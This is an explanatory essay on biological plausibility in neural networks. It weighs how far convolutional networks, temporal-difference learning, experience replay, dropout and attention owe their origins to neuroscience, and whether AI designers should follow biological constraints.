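# Should Neural Networks Be Built Like Brains? Biological Plausibility and Progress in Machine Learning

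## What is a biologically plausible neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It is biologically plausible to the degree that its parts and its learning process could exist in a real nervous system, given what neuroscientists know. The idea of an artificial neural network dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as on-off switches and worked out what networks of them could compute. Modern versions recognise images, write software and prove theorems, and most people who build them do not ask whether a brain could work the same way.

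Researchers disagree about how much biological plausibility should matter. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue that the major advances in AI came from neuroscience, and they look to it for the next generation of designs. They call their programme NeuroAI, which uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to study the brain. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano takes the opposite view in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, and expects the two fields to continue to diverge.

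### Neurons and artificial units

A nerve cell, or neuron, has a branching tree of dendrites that collects signals, a cell body, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. Most neurons connect at synapses, narrow gaps into which one cell releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) that raise the next cell's voltage (excitation) or lower it (inhibition). When the voltage near the start of the axon crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse of nearly standard size, which triggers the release of neurotransmitter at the axon's far end. Neurons in the central nervous system typically receive thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, according to Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024), in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, so a single synapse usually contributes little. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to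 Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of those connections.

The artificial unit keeps the summing and the threshold and little else. Its output is

$$y = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

where each $x_i$ is an input, each weight $w_i$ plays the part of a synapse's strength, and the bias $b$ sets how easily the unit becomes active. The function $\phi$ is a nonlinearity. A common choice is $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such bend, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and depth would add nothing.

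Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine that the 1943 scheme is "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. The scheme does omit many features of those systems.

Biological neurons send pulses, called spikes, while the units in a standard artificial neural network send numbers. Each number can be read as a firing rate, which is a fair summary for some cells. For example, maggots have a neuron that fires faster the more the body stretches. But Whittington and Dorrell (2026) note in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that neurons sometimes compute with the timing of individual spikes, which a rate doesn't record. Spiking neural networks keep this timing because their units do send pulses. Standard networks also leave out continuous time. A neuron's voltage rises and leaks away continuously, while a program updates its units in discrete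 steps.

The formula loses more by simplifying dendrites than it appears to. It copies the textbook picture, in which dendrites are passive wires that feed a sum. Stingl and colleagues describe how two inputs arriving together on one branch can set off a local spike in the dendrite much bigger than the two inputs added up, whereas the same inputs on separate branches may simply add. Some branches respond most strongly when neighbouring synapses fire in order from the tip towards the cell body. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to imitate a single neuron, which is one measure of what the formula misses. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* adds that networks of a fixed size imitate human cortical neurons less accurately than rat ones, apparently because the human cells have larger and more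 complex dendritic trees. The networks in that comparison imitated detailed computer models of neurons, not living cells, so any errors in those models carry over to the results.

Neurons in the brain are also more varied than the units in an artificial network, which are usually interchangeable before training. The brain has hundreds of subtypes of inhibitory interneuron alone, with different functions (Etter, 2025, *The brain as a blueprint*). One class inhibits the dendrites of excitatory cells. Another inhibits the first class, briefly lifting that inhibition so that the synapses on those dendrites can change. The brain also has neuromodulators, which have no counterpart in a standard network. These chemicals spread widely and alter the behaviour of whole circuits over seconds or minutes.

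The last omission is a rule about signs. Dale's principle, in the form that modellers use, holds that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. It is a rule of thumb, and biologists know of exceptions (some dopamine neurons also release glutamate, an excitatory transmitter). An artificial unit ignores it freely and may have a positive weight to one neighbour and a negative weight to the next. In a network whose units feed one another through a matrix of weights $W$, each column of $W$ holds the outgoing weights of one unit, so the principle demands that every column have a single sign. The usual way to enforce this is to write

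$$W = QD$$

where $Q$ has no negative entries and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s, one for each unit.

Earlier networks of this kind fixed $D$ at the start and often trained badly. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the signs learnable and chose starting weights that keep the network's activity from growing out of control. Their network matched an unconstrained one on 20 small memory and decision tasks. It did better than the unconstrained network when trained on four of the tasks in rotation, where networks tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones, and it earned higher rewards in two simulated control problems. These small tests don't show how the rule would affect a large language model, but they do show that a biological restriction need not reduce performance. Making the signs learnable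 also makes the network less realistic, because a unit can switch from excitatory to inhibitory during training, which a real neuron does not ordinarily do.

### Training, and three designs

A network starts with more or less random weights. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and a gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. Each weight $w$ then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

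$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. For example, a single unit with no bias or nonlinearity, a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 outputs 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4 and the gradient is $2(1-3)\times 2 = -8$. With $\eta = 0.01$, one step changes the weight to 0.58, which raises the output to 1.16 and lowers the loss to about 3.4. Training a large model means updating billions of weights at once in this way, many times, on many examples.

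The main difficulty in training a network with many layers is credit assignment, which means working out how much each connection contributed to the error. The standard method, backpropagation, sends errors backward through the network to compute every weight's gradient. Most neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do exactly that.

One of the three designs that recur in the dispute is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Its early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and its later layers combine these into parts and objects.

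A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at the next time step. It processes a sentence or a sound piece by piece and keeps information about earlier pieces in its internal state.

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token can draw directly on other tokens in the input through an operation called attention, which calculates how relevant they are.

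### Plausible at which level?

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of analysis. The computational level states the problem, the algorithmic level gives the procedure and how it represents data, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, illustrates these levels with sorting. Putting numbers in ascending order is the problem, quicksort and bubble sort are two algorithms for it, and the computer that runs them is the implementation. Many algorithms can solve one problem, and many machines can run one algorithm, so two systems that match at one level may still differ at the levels below it.

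A network can therefore resemble the brain in some ways and not in others. Whittington and Dorrell give the example of recurrent networks trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. These networks learn a mechanism that neuroscientists also find in flies and mammals, called a continuous attractor, in which a patch of activity stays in place among the cells when the animal is still and shifts when it moves. The networks and the animals solve the same problem and, as far as anyone can tell, use the same algorithm. But ordinary recurrent networks have no spikes or dendrites, and engineers usually train them by backpropagation.

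Plausibility also varies by degree within a level. Even for a single neuron, researchers measure it in several ways. *An Optimization Framework for Automated Assessment of Biological Plausibility of Spiking Neurons* (2026) describes Eugene Izhikevich's measure, which counts how many of 20 behaviours seen in real neurons a model can reproduce. Other researchers fit their models directly to recordings. For learning, a common test is locality, which means that a computation uses only signals available where it takes place. *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions* (2022) presents a learning scheme that is local between layers but may not be local within a layer, at the level of individual neurons.

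Whether a network seems biologically plausible also depends on which brain cells are considered. Buonomano's essay in The Transmitter calls transformers strikingly un-brain-like, partly because attention multiplies one set of activities by another, whereas most network operations multiply activities by stored weights. Multiplying activities together would be difficult for neurons to implement. MIT's *AI models are powerful, but are they biologically plausible?* reports a mathematical model in which neurons and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal supporting cell, could together carry out a transformer's computation. The model is a hypothesis about what these cells could do and is not evidence that they do it.

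Love thinks researchers should drop the term "biologically plausible". Suppose one model of object recognition learns by backpropagation and predicts recordings from the visual system very well, while another has a learning rule based on the dendrites of real cortical cells but predicts the recordings poorly. Either could be called more plausible, because in ordinary usage, Love says, the word comes down to "fitting the data one values". Researchers would do better to name the data and compare models on it. This is a strong objection to the label used on its own, but a weaker one to a specific claim that can be checked, such as "this rule uses only signals present at the synapse". Thompson's 2020 dissertation, excerpted as *On using deep neural networks as models of sensory systems*, similarly concludes that the long list of differences between networks and brains has no general implication,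 though a particular difference may matter a great deal to a particular question.

To judge which differences from the brain are likely to matter, Whittington and Dorrell separate biological details that constrain an algorithm from those that merely serve whichever algorithm is running. In a computer, finite memory constrains what programs can do, while the exact chemistry of the silicon is vital to all programs equally. They guess that much of the constraint in brains comes from two facts about neurons: firing rates cannot be negative, and activity uses energy. Ion channels, spikes and dendrites would mostly serve the algorithm. They admit that this is "a long way from substantiated", and their best cases come from navigation and memory rather than vision, for which nobody can yet state the brain's algorithm.

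### Four roles for biology

Biology's strictest role is as a binding constraint, which rules out a design because brains do not or could not work that way. Dale's principle is a binding constraint for a modeller who refuses to consider any network that breaks it. Projects that try to copy neural circuits in detail, such as the Blue Brain Project, come close to treating all of biology this way.

Biology can also serve as inspiration, a source of ideas that an engineer can keep, change or drop. The best-known case for this approach is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), written largely at the AI company DeepMind. The paper argues that the space of possible designs is vast and that probably very few of them yield general intelligence, so it makes sense to study the brain, the one working example. It treats biological plausibility as "a guide,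 not a strict requirement", and looks for insights at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, with much less interest in the implementation level.

They also propose a third use for biology, which is to check algorithms after engineers have invented them. If neuroscientists later find the same algorithm in the brain, that suggests it belongs in a general intelligence and deserves more work even if the current version is disappointing. Such a match is an example of convergence, in which engineers and evolution independently arrive at similar solutions. How much it proves is debatable, because brains evolved with slow cells and limited energy, and a solution may be common in brains because it suits those limits rather than because it is good in general.

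Finally, designers might give biology no role at all and look only at results. Backpropagation is the usual example. Lake and colleagues, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), call it "a very good thing" that worries about plausibility did not hold back research on it, and add that such worries usually rest on simplified assumptions about the brain that are wrong in many details. Still, it is hard to find anyone who defends this position in full. Lake and colleagues value neuroscience as an inspiration, and Buonomano expects AI to go on borrowing from it. People disagree instead about how much effort to spend looking for ideas in the brain, and whether designers should ever have to follow a biological rule.

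### Three aims

The answer depends on whether the network is meant to be capable, to explain the brain or to be safe. A capable system performs well. An explanation of the brain has to account for what brains do and how they do it, including their mistakes. A safe system is one that people can rely on not to do serious harm and can correct when it goes wrong. Some writers treat building intelligence and explaining it as one project. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (van Gerven, 2017) holds that researchers would achieve both if they could construct synthetic brains that match the adaptive behaviour of real ones, but short of that complete success the two aims remain separate.

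Whether a network should follow Dale's principle depends on its purpose. A model meant to explain how inhibitory interneurons control learning in the cortex has to follow it, because a network whose units each have both excitatory and inhibitory outputs has no inhibitory neurons to study. An engineer who wants a better language model has reason to adopt the principle only if it improves performance, speed or cost.

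Restricting the sign of a unit's connections does not directly affect the system's goals, but it might help safety indirectly by making the network easier to interpret. When Wang and colleagues trained their restricted network to pick the stronger of two noisy signals, its units formed two groups, each exciting itself and inhibiting the other. Neuroscientists had already proposed this circuit for such decisions. The unrestricted network solved the task with no such visible structure. Whittington and Dorrell likewise say that non-negative activity and energy limits make artificial networks easier to interpret. But a two-choice task is far simpler than what a language model does, and engineers who want interpretable circuits could impose the same restrictions whether or not brains obey them.

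## How much of today's AI came from neuroscience?

Part of the case for brain-inspired design is historical. If neuroscience supplied the main ideas behind today's AI, it is reasonable to expect it to supply more. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument. The white paper's 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern neural networks. It describes neuroscience as "an important driver of progress" in AI and calls for large investments in NeuroAI. Its main examples are convolutional networks, which it traces to recordings from the visual system of cats, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which it traces to research on animals.

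Hassabis and colleagues gave a longer list in 2017. They conceded that AI researchers seemed to have drifted away from neuroscience, but argued that many recent methods still drew on it, "sometimes without explicit acknowledgment".

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went over the same history but concluded that, although the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction". He argues that a researcher looking at recordings of neurons has to know what pattern to look for, and that this knowledge has usually come from outside biology. Neuroscientists took information theory from Claude Shannon's work on communication to explain how the senses encode the world efficiently, Fourier analysis from mathematics to describe vision, and statistical mechanics from physics to model memory.

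AI researchers are usually said to borrow principles from the brain and leave out the details. Gershman agrees that nobody could copy all the details, but he sees two problems. If inspiration can be arbitrarily loose, the word means little. Researchers also need a theory of the computation before they look at the data, so that they can decide which details to keep. Zador and colleagues partly concede the second problem, since they describe sorting the important details from the rest as the greatest challenge for their programme. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou concludes that neuroscience gives AI researchers "directional inspirations" about what to attempt, while the methods come from mathematics and engineering.

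Gershman's argument doesn't settle the matter by itself, because a researcher may need a theory to make sense of the data and still learn something from the data that the theory would not have provided. To find out whether that happened with a particular method, one has to ask what biologists knew, what engineers took from it, what they changed, and whether the method worked because of the change. But *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) points out that training even a simple model takes long hours of debugging and adjustment, so it is often very hard to tell whether a design succeeded because of the idea from the brain or because of some choice made along the way.

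### Convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex of cats while showing the animals spots and bars of light. Each cell responded only to light in one part of the visual field, its receptive field. Some cells, which they called simple, were excited by light in one region and inhibited by light just beside it, so each responded best to a bar or edge at a particular place and angle. Other cells, which they called complex, responded to an edge at the right angle anywhere within a somewhat larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell pools the signals of several simple cells.

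Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a program, which he described in *Neocognitron* (1980). The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells, modelled on simple cells, detect a feature at one place. C-cells, modelled on complex cells, respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells detects the feature. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, so the features become larger and their exact position matters less at each stage. The network learned "without a teacher", meaning from unlabelled patterns. After Fukushima had shown it a set of patterns repeatedly, each pattern activated a single C-cell in the last layer, and that cell kept responding when the pattern moved or when its shape or size changed slightly.

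Fukushima also made a simplification that has lasted. All the S-cells that look for a given feature are copies of one another, shifted to different places. LeCun's network for reading handwritten digits, from 1989, kept the copies and changed the training. LeCun (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained every connection by backpropagation, whereas in earlier work on the task researchers had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand. The output of such a set of copies is a feature map, a grid showing where in the image the feature appears. For a filter five pixels wide and five high, the unit at position $(i,j)$ in the map computes

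$$y_{ij} = \phi\Big(b + \sum_{a=0}^{4}\sum_{c=0}^{4} w_{ac}\,x_{i+a,\,j+c}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the image. The weights $w_{ac}$ do not depend on $i$ or $j$, so every unit in the map uses the same ones.

Copying one filter across an image can save more weights than limiting each unit to a small patch. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits into an image of 28 by 28 pixels at 24 positions along each side, so the feature map has 24 × 24 = 576 units. If every unit received all 784 pixels, the map would need 451,584 weights, leaving biases aside. Local receptive fields, which Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat, limit each unit to its own patch of 25 pixels and reduce the number to 14,400, a factor of about 31. Using the same filter at every position reduces it to 25, a further factor of 576.

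Using identical filters also lets the network learn more from each image. The gradient for a shared weight sums the contributions from all 576 positions, so a pen stroke in the top left corner improves the detection of similar strokes in the bottom right. Without sharing, each filter would learn only from the part of the image it covers.

Cells in the visual cortex differ from one another. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that some simple cells had long narrow centres with wide flanks, while others had large centres with slit-shaped flanks. In many cells the two flanks differed in size and shape. Receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide spread given that the region of sharpest vision covers about 1 degree. Of the 45 cells they tested for eye preference, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either. Gershman argues from these differences that the assumption of identical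 filters contradicted the biology from the start. He adds that Fukushima and his successors also left out the cells' sensitivity to motion, their preference for one eye and their baseline firing rates.

Some of this evidence is weaker than Gershman suggests. A convolutional layer usually has many feature maps, each with its own filter, so an experimenter sampling its units at random would also find varied receptive fields. The design does require the same set of filters at every position. That conflicts with a later paper by Hubel and Wiesel, from 1974, which Fukushima did not cite and which found that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze.

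The engineers who adopted shared weights justified them by the nature of images and did not appeal to the cortex. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio argue that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in the rest of it. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), which reports a network trained on US Postal Service digits, also derives its constraints "from the task domain".

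Convolutional networks took local receptive fields, alternating filtering and pooling, and stacked layers from visual neuroscience, as Hassabis and colleagues maintain, but shared weights and backpropagation came from elsewhere. A network that copied the cat's visual system more faithfully, with separate weights at each position, would have needed hundreds of times as many weights. More data might have made up for that, but data and computing power were scarce in 1989.

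Engineers might also have reached the design without Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. Sliding one filter across a signal was already a standard operation in signal processing, and *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* names it as a second source of convolutional networks, alongside the work on receptive fields. Still, Fukushima did start from Hubel and Wiesel's findings, and his arrangement of layers lasted.

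### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has to deal with delay. A good move in backgammon may not pay off until the end of the game, and the player then has to work out which of many moves deserves the credit. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does this by learning to predict. It gives each situation, or state, a value $V$, which is an estimate of the reward still to come, and corrects the estimate at every step:

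$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows it, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one made a step later. The learner can therefore use each change in its expectations to improve its estimates, without waiting for the end of the game.

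Psychologists had long studied a similar problem in animals. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to salivate at the bell. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from such pairings in proportion to how much the outcome surprises them. For a single signal their rule is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the reward that the animal receives at the end of the trial. This already contains a prediction error, but it cannot explain second-order conditioning. Suppose an animal learns that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then plays a tone before the light and gives no food. The animal comes to respond to the tone, although food never followed it. By Rescorla and Wagner's rule the tone should gain nothing, since $\lambda$ is zero.

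TD learning handles this case easily. Let the light have a value of 1 after the first stage, and set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. When the light follows the tone for the first time, the prediction error is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, and the tone's value rises to 0.5. The light's value stands in for the missing reward. (When no food follows the light, the error is $-1$ and the light's own value falls to 0.5, so the effect will not last if the food never returns.)

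Hassabis and colleagues take this as evidence for their view, writing that the development of TD methods was "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning, particularly second-order conditioning. TD methods later became a core technology in programs that play backgammon and Go, and in robot control.

Gershman argues from the publication dates that data on animal conditioning were not a powerful source of inspiration for TD learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the two researchers most responsible for the theory, published their first major paper on classical conditioning in 1981. They worked out the mathematics of reinforcement learning in the years that followed, and Sutton set out the logic of TD learning in a 1988 paper. In a 1990 book chapter, they used the new algorithm to explain conditioning, relying on largely the same experimental data as in 1981. If the data had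 been a powerful source of inspiration, Gershman argues, they should have found the algorithm in 1981, but they still lacked a clear statement of the problem. Once they had one, it improved their account of animal learning.

The delay shows that the data alone were not enough, but Sutton and Barto may still have needed them, since a scientist can think about a problem for years before finding the mathematics that solves it. Gershman does not claim that they could have done without the data. He agrees that studies of animal learning inspired the algorithm, "but only in a fairly weak sense". Reinforcement learning also grew out of control theory and dynamic programming, a mathematical method for making decisions in sequence. Dynamic programming likewise defines the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the state after it.

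The link to the brain came later. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that certain cells that release the neurotransmitter dopamine behave much like the prediction error. The cells fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a signal predicts the reward, they fire at the signal instead, and their firing drops if the reward then fails to arrive. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the best-known account of this match in 1997, nine years after Sutton's paper. The algorithm gave neuroscientists a hypothesis about what the dopamine cells compute.

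This order of events weakens a claim in the white paper by Zador and colleagues, which says that reinforcement learning drew "a direct line of inspiration" from animal behaviour and from neural activity during learning. One of the works it cites in support is the 1997 paper, which may have encouraged later researchers but cannot have inspired an algorithm from 1988. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) give the correct sequence in *AI and Neuroscience*, a shorter article for DeepMind's website. The original idea came from psychology, machine learning researchers developed it, and the results then helped to explain dopamine. Gershman prefers the term "convergence" for such a match between an algorithm and the brain, and considers it a weaker but more reliable guide than inspiration.

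Much of this dispute depends on what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues define it to include psychology and every other field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces. By that definition, TD learning is a fair example of their claim, because Sutton and Barto wanted to explain how animals learn. If neuroscience means the study of nerve cells and circuits, it contributed very little to TD learning. The distinction matters for funding, because the success of research on animal behaviour is a poor argument for spending money on maps of neural circuits.

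### Neurons, replay, dropout and attention

The artificial neuron is AI's oldest borrowing from neuroscience and the hardest to dispute. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* notes that McCulloch and Pitts, who proposed it, were also inspired by Alan Turing's definition of computation, and that their work in turn inspired Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, an early network that learned from its mistakes.

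Later engineers had to replace the on-off output of the 1943 neuron with a graded one to train networks with backpropagation, which uses gradients to adjust weights. An on-off unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. Graded outputs provide a usable gradient. They can also be read as firing rates, so the change is less of a break with biology than it seems, but engineers made it for the gradient.

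Zador and colleagues also trace the ordinary digital computer to the brain, since John von Neumann drew on what was then known about the brain when he designed the computer's architecture. That may be true, but by this standard all software that runs on such computers, including spreadsheets, owes something to neuroscience, so the claim doesn't distinguish neural networks from other software.

Experience replay seems to borrow a much more specific idea from neuroscience. As a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories, fire in sequence, each at a particular place. While the rat rests, the same cells fire again in the same order. Disrupting this replay makes the rat perform worse afterwards. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score, similarly stores some of its experiences and learns from them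 again later. Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory "directly inspired" the technique. In those theories, the hippocampus records single events quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly.

But the theorists had artificial networks in mind when they proposed the two memory systems. As Hassabis and colleagues explain, the theory was meant to solve catastrophic forgetting, in which a conventional network overwrites what it learned on one task when it trains on a second. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist, had also introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning by 1992, before neuroscientists published their main recordings of replay in sleeping rats. DQN's replay also differs from the rat's, because it draws random samples of past experience instead of repeating a sequence. Random sampling accounts for much of the benefit, since successive moments in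 a game are so alike that learning from them in order makes training unstable. The engineering problem led to a theory of the brain, which then gave engineers some encouragement, so it is hard to say which field influenced the other more.

Dropout is less closely connected to biology. During training it switches off a random selection of units for each example, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular other units. This often improves the network's performance on examples it has not seen. Hassabis and colleagues trace the idea to the irregular firing of neurons. Signaling in the brain is certainly unreliable, and at some synapses only about one signal in ten gets across. But dropout usually stops when training ends, and all the units then take part, whereas the noise in a brain continues for life. Nobody is sure what neural noise is for. Researchers have proposed that it helps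 the brain escape from poor solutions, represent probabilities or explore, but Gershman observes that such proposals typically come from engineering. Engineers could learn from the brain that a network can work with unreliable parts, but not why they should make parts unreliable.

Attention methods came to resemble biological attention less as they improved. Primates move their attention from one region of a scene to the next rather than examining the whole scene at once. Hassabis and colleagues describe networks that similarly took a series of glimpses at an image, choosing where to look after each one. One of these networks could ignore irrelevant objects in a cluttered picture, and the computation it needed grew more slowly with image size. Researchers then built networks that could select items from their own memory in a similar way, which brought advances in machine translation. The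 transformer resembles primate attention even less, because it does not move a single focus from place to place.

Zador, the white paper's first author, accepts that transformers, the most successful of these designs, do not support his case. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, he called them "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI" because they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. Transformers underlie most large language models, so this exception matters a good deal in estimating how much today's AI owes to neuroscience. In 2022 the white paper said that language models were still very poor at some kinds of reasoning and that AI would likely need new inspiration from natural intelligence. Language models have since become far better at reasoning, largely without such inspiration.

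The white paper, however, proposed a broader target, an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal has to match the behaviour of a real one. An artificial beaver would build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would jump through trees. Progress in language is weak evidence about whether neuroscience would help AI pass this test.

### The people who kept going

Neuroscience also encouraged researchers to work on neural networks, an influence that tracing individual methods will not reveal. Neural networks were out of favour for long periods. In the early 1980s, most AI researchers worked on systems that manipulated symbols according to logical rules, and someone who wanted to work on networks needed a reason to expect more from them than they had yet delivered. The brain provided one, because it is a network of simple units that learns and is intelligent, which shows that such networks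 can be intelligent.

Hassabis and colleagues name Donald Hebb, Warren McCulloch, Marvin Minsky and Geoffrey Hinton as founders of AI who started out wanting to understand the brain. Much of the important work on neural networks in the late twentieth century took place in departments of psychology and neurophysiology. When backpropagation became widely known in the 1980s, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what it meant for the study of intelligence. They called their approach parallel distributed processing, and held that thinking emerges from many simple units working at once.

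This is a good reply to Gershman as far as it goes. He tests where the content of an idea came from, which would give no credit to a belief that kept people working on an idea from somewhere else. Without that belief, few people might have been left to train large networks when computers became fast enough. The belief also did not have to be accurate. Someone who thought that the cortex used backpropagation would have had a reason to carry on, even though they would have been wrong, as far as most neuroscientists can tell.

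The argument has limits, though. Minsky, who is on the list, began with neural networks, but in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on what simple networks could not compute, and many researchers took it as a reason to give up on neural networks. An interest in the brain evidently did not commit anyone to them. We also hear mostly about the people who persisted and succeeded. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* makes a similar point about methods, noting that researchers publish the brain-inspired ideas that work and that nobody has a count of the ones that failed. Finally, a reason to persist with neural networks in 1985 is of little use to an engineer now, because nobody needs persuading that they work.

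### Counting citations

Histories like these depend on which examples the historian picks. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, tried to avoid this by analysing citations between the two fields. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he reports that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience gets from AI is tools, such as software for analysing data, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

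The result fits the cases above, since receptive fields and conditioning are classical concepts that were decades old by the time deep learning took off. Zador and colleagues likewise write in their white paper that much of machine learning now builds on its own earlier methods, and that only a minority of researchers draw on modern neuroscience.

Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section argue that Duarte's analysis makes the influence look too small. One holds that citation graphs may underestimate it, and proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The criticism is reasonable, since an engineer who learns about convolution from a programming course will not cite Hubel and Wiesel, and Hinton's training in psychology does not appear in any list of references. But citations can also overstate the influence. Researchers often arrive at a method by other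 means and then cite a finding about the brain to make the method sound natural. The white paper's use of the 1997 dopamine study shows how easily a discovery made after a method can be listed as an inspiration for it.

The other commentary argues that neuroscience has a substantial footprint in AI, citing the rising absolute number of AI papers it has inspired. It also cites the many design choices in current AI tools that parallel supposed properties of the brain. But neuroscience's role could shrink even as the number of papers rises. If these papers doubled while the field grew fourfold, their share would halve. The parallels are even weaker evidence, because developers may have arrived at those designs without drawing on neuroscience.

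A simple citation count also treats papers about how the brain works the same as papers about statistical methods. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience centre at MIT, looked at which of its own papers AI researchers cite most. The most cited comes from Mriganka Sur's research on how experience rewires the brain. Several others in the top 25 concern Matthew Wilson's work on how the hippocampus represents and replays journeys through a maze, and others deal with working memory and attention. But the list also includes papers on Emery Brown's statistical methods for finding patterns in neural activity, which engineers can use without adopting any idea about how brains work.

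Few people on either side deny that the two fields have grown apart. Hassabis and colleagues say both grew so complex that researchers in each stopped following the other's work. In Duarte's account, building intelligent machines became a separate discipline with its own aims and successes. David Sussillo, one of the white paper's 27 authors, is a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a position at Stanford. His interview in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) traces the fields' common roots and later divergence. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer AI useful insights in the long term.

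People disagree about why so little recent neuroscience has reached AI. The white paper calls this "a missed opportunity", which assumes that the newer findings would have been useful if more engineers had known about them. But engineers may have taken the ideas that were easy to use, and the rest may be too detailed or too uncertain to help. Researchers can find out which explanation is right by trying to use recent findings in AI, since citations are consistent with both.

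Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, successfully applied an idea from recent work on synapses to artificial networks. Neuroscientists had found that when a mouse learns a task, some of the small spines on its dendrites grow and stay enlarged for months, and that erasing those changes makes the animal forget. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere protected artificial networks in a similar way by slowing down learning in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Each of these weights behaves as if a spring held it near its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight. Networks trained this way could learn several tasks in turn with much less forgetting. But the method has not become a standard part of training large language models, whose developers mostly limit forgetting by mixing different kinds of data.

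## What did researchers learn by ignoring the brain?

Most engineers who build neural networks never decided to reject neuroscience. They tried things, kept whatever lowered the error, and did not ask whether a brain could do the same. The case for leaving them free to work this way runs as follows:

1. Engineers can test a network design cheaply, because it is only a program.
2. Nobody knows in advance which details of the brain matter for intelligence.
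3. A rule that demands biological plausibility will therefore exclude good designs along with bad ones.
4. Free trial and error has already produced reliable knowledge that theory did not supply.

If all this is true, engineers who want capable systems should not accept biological constraints.

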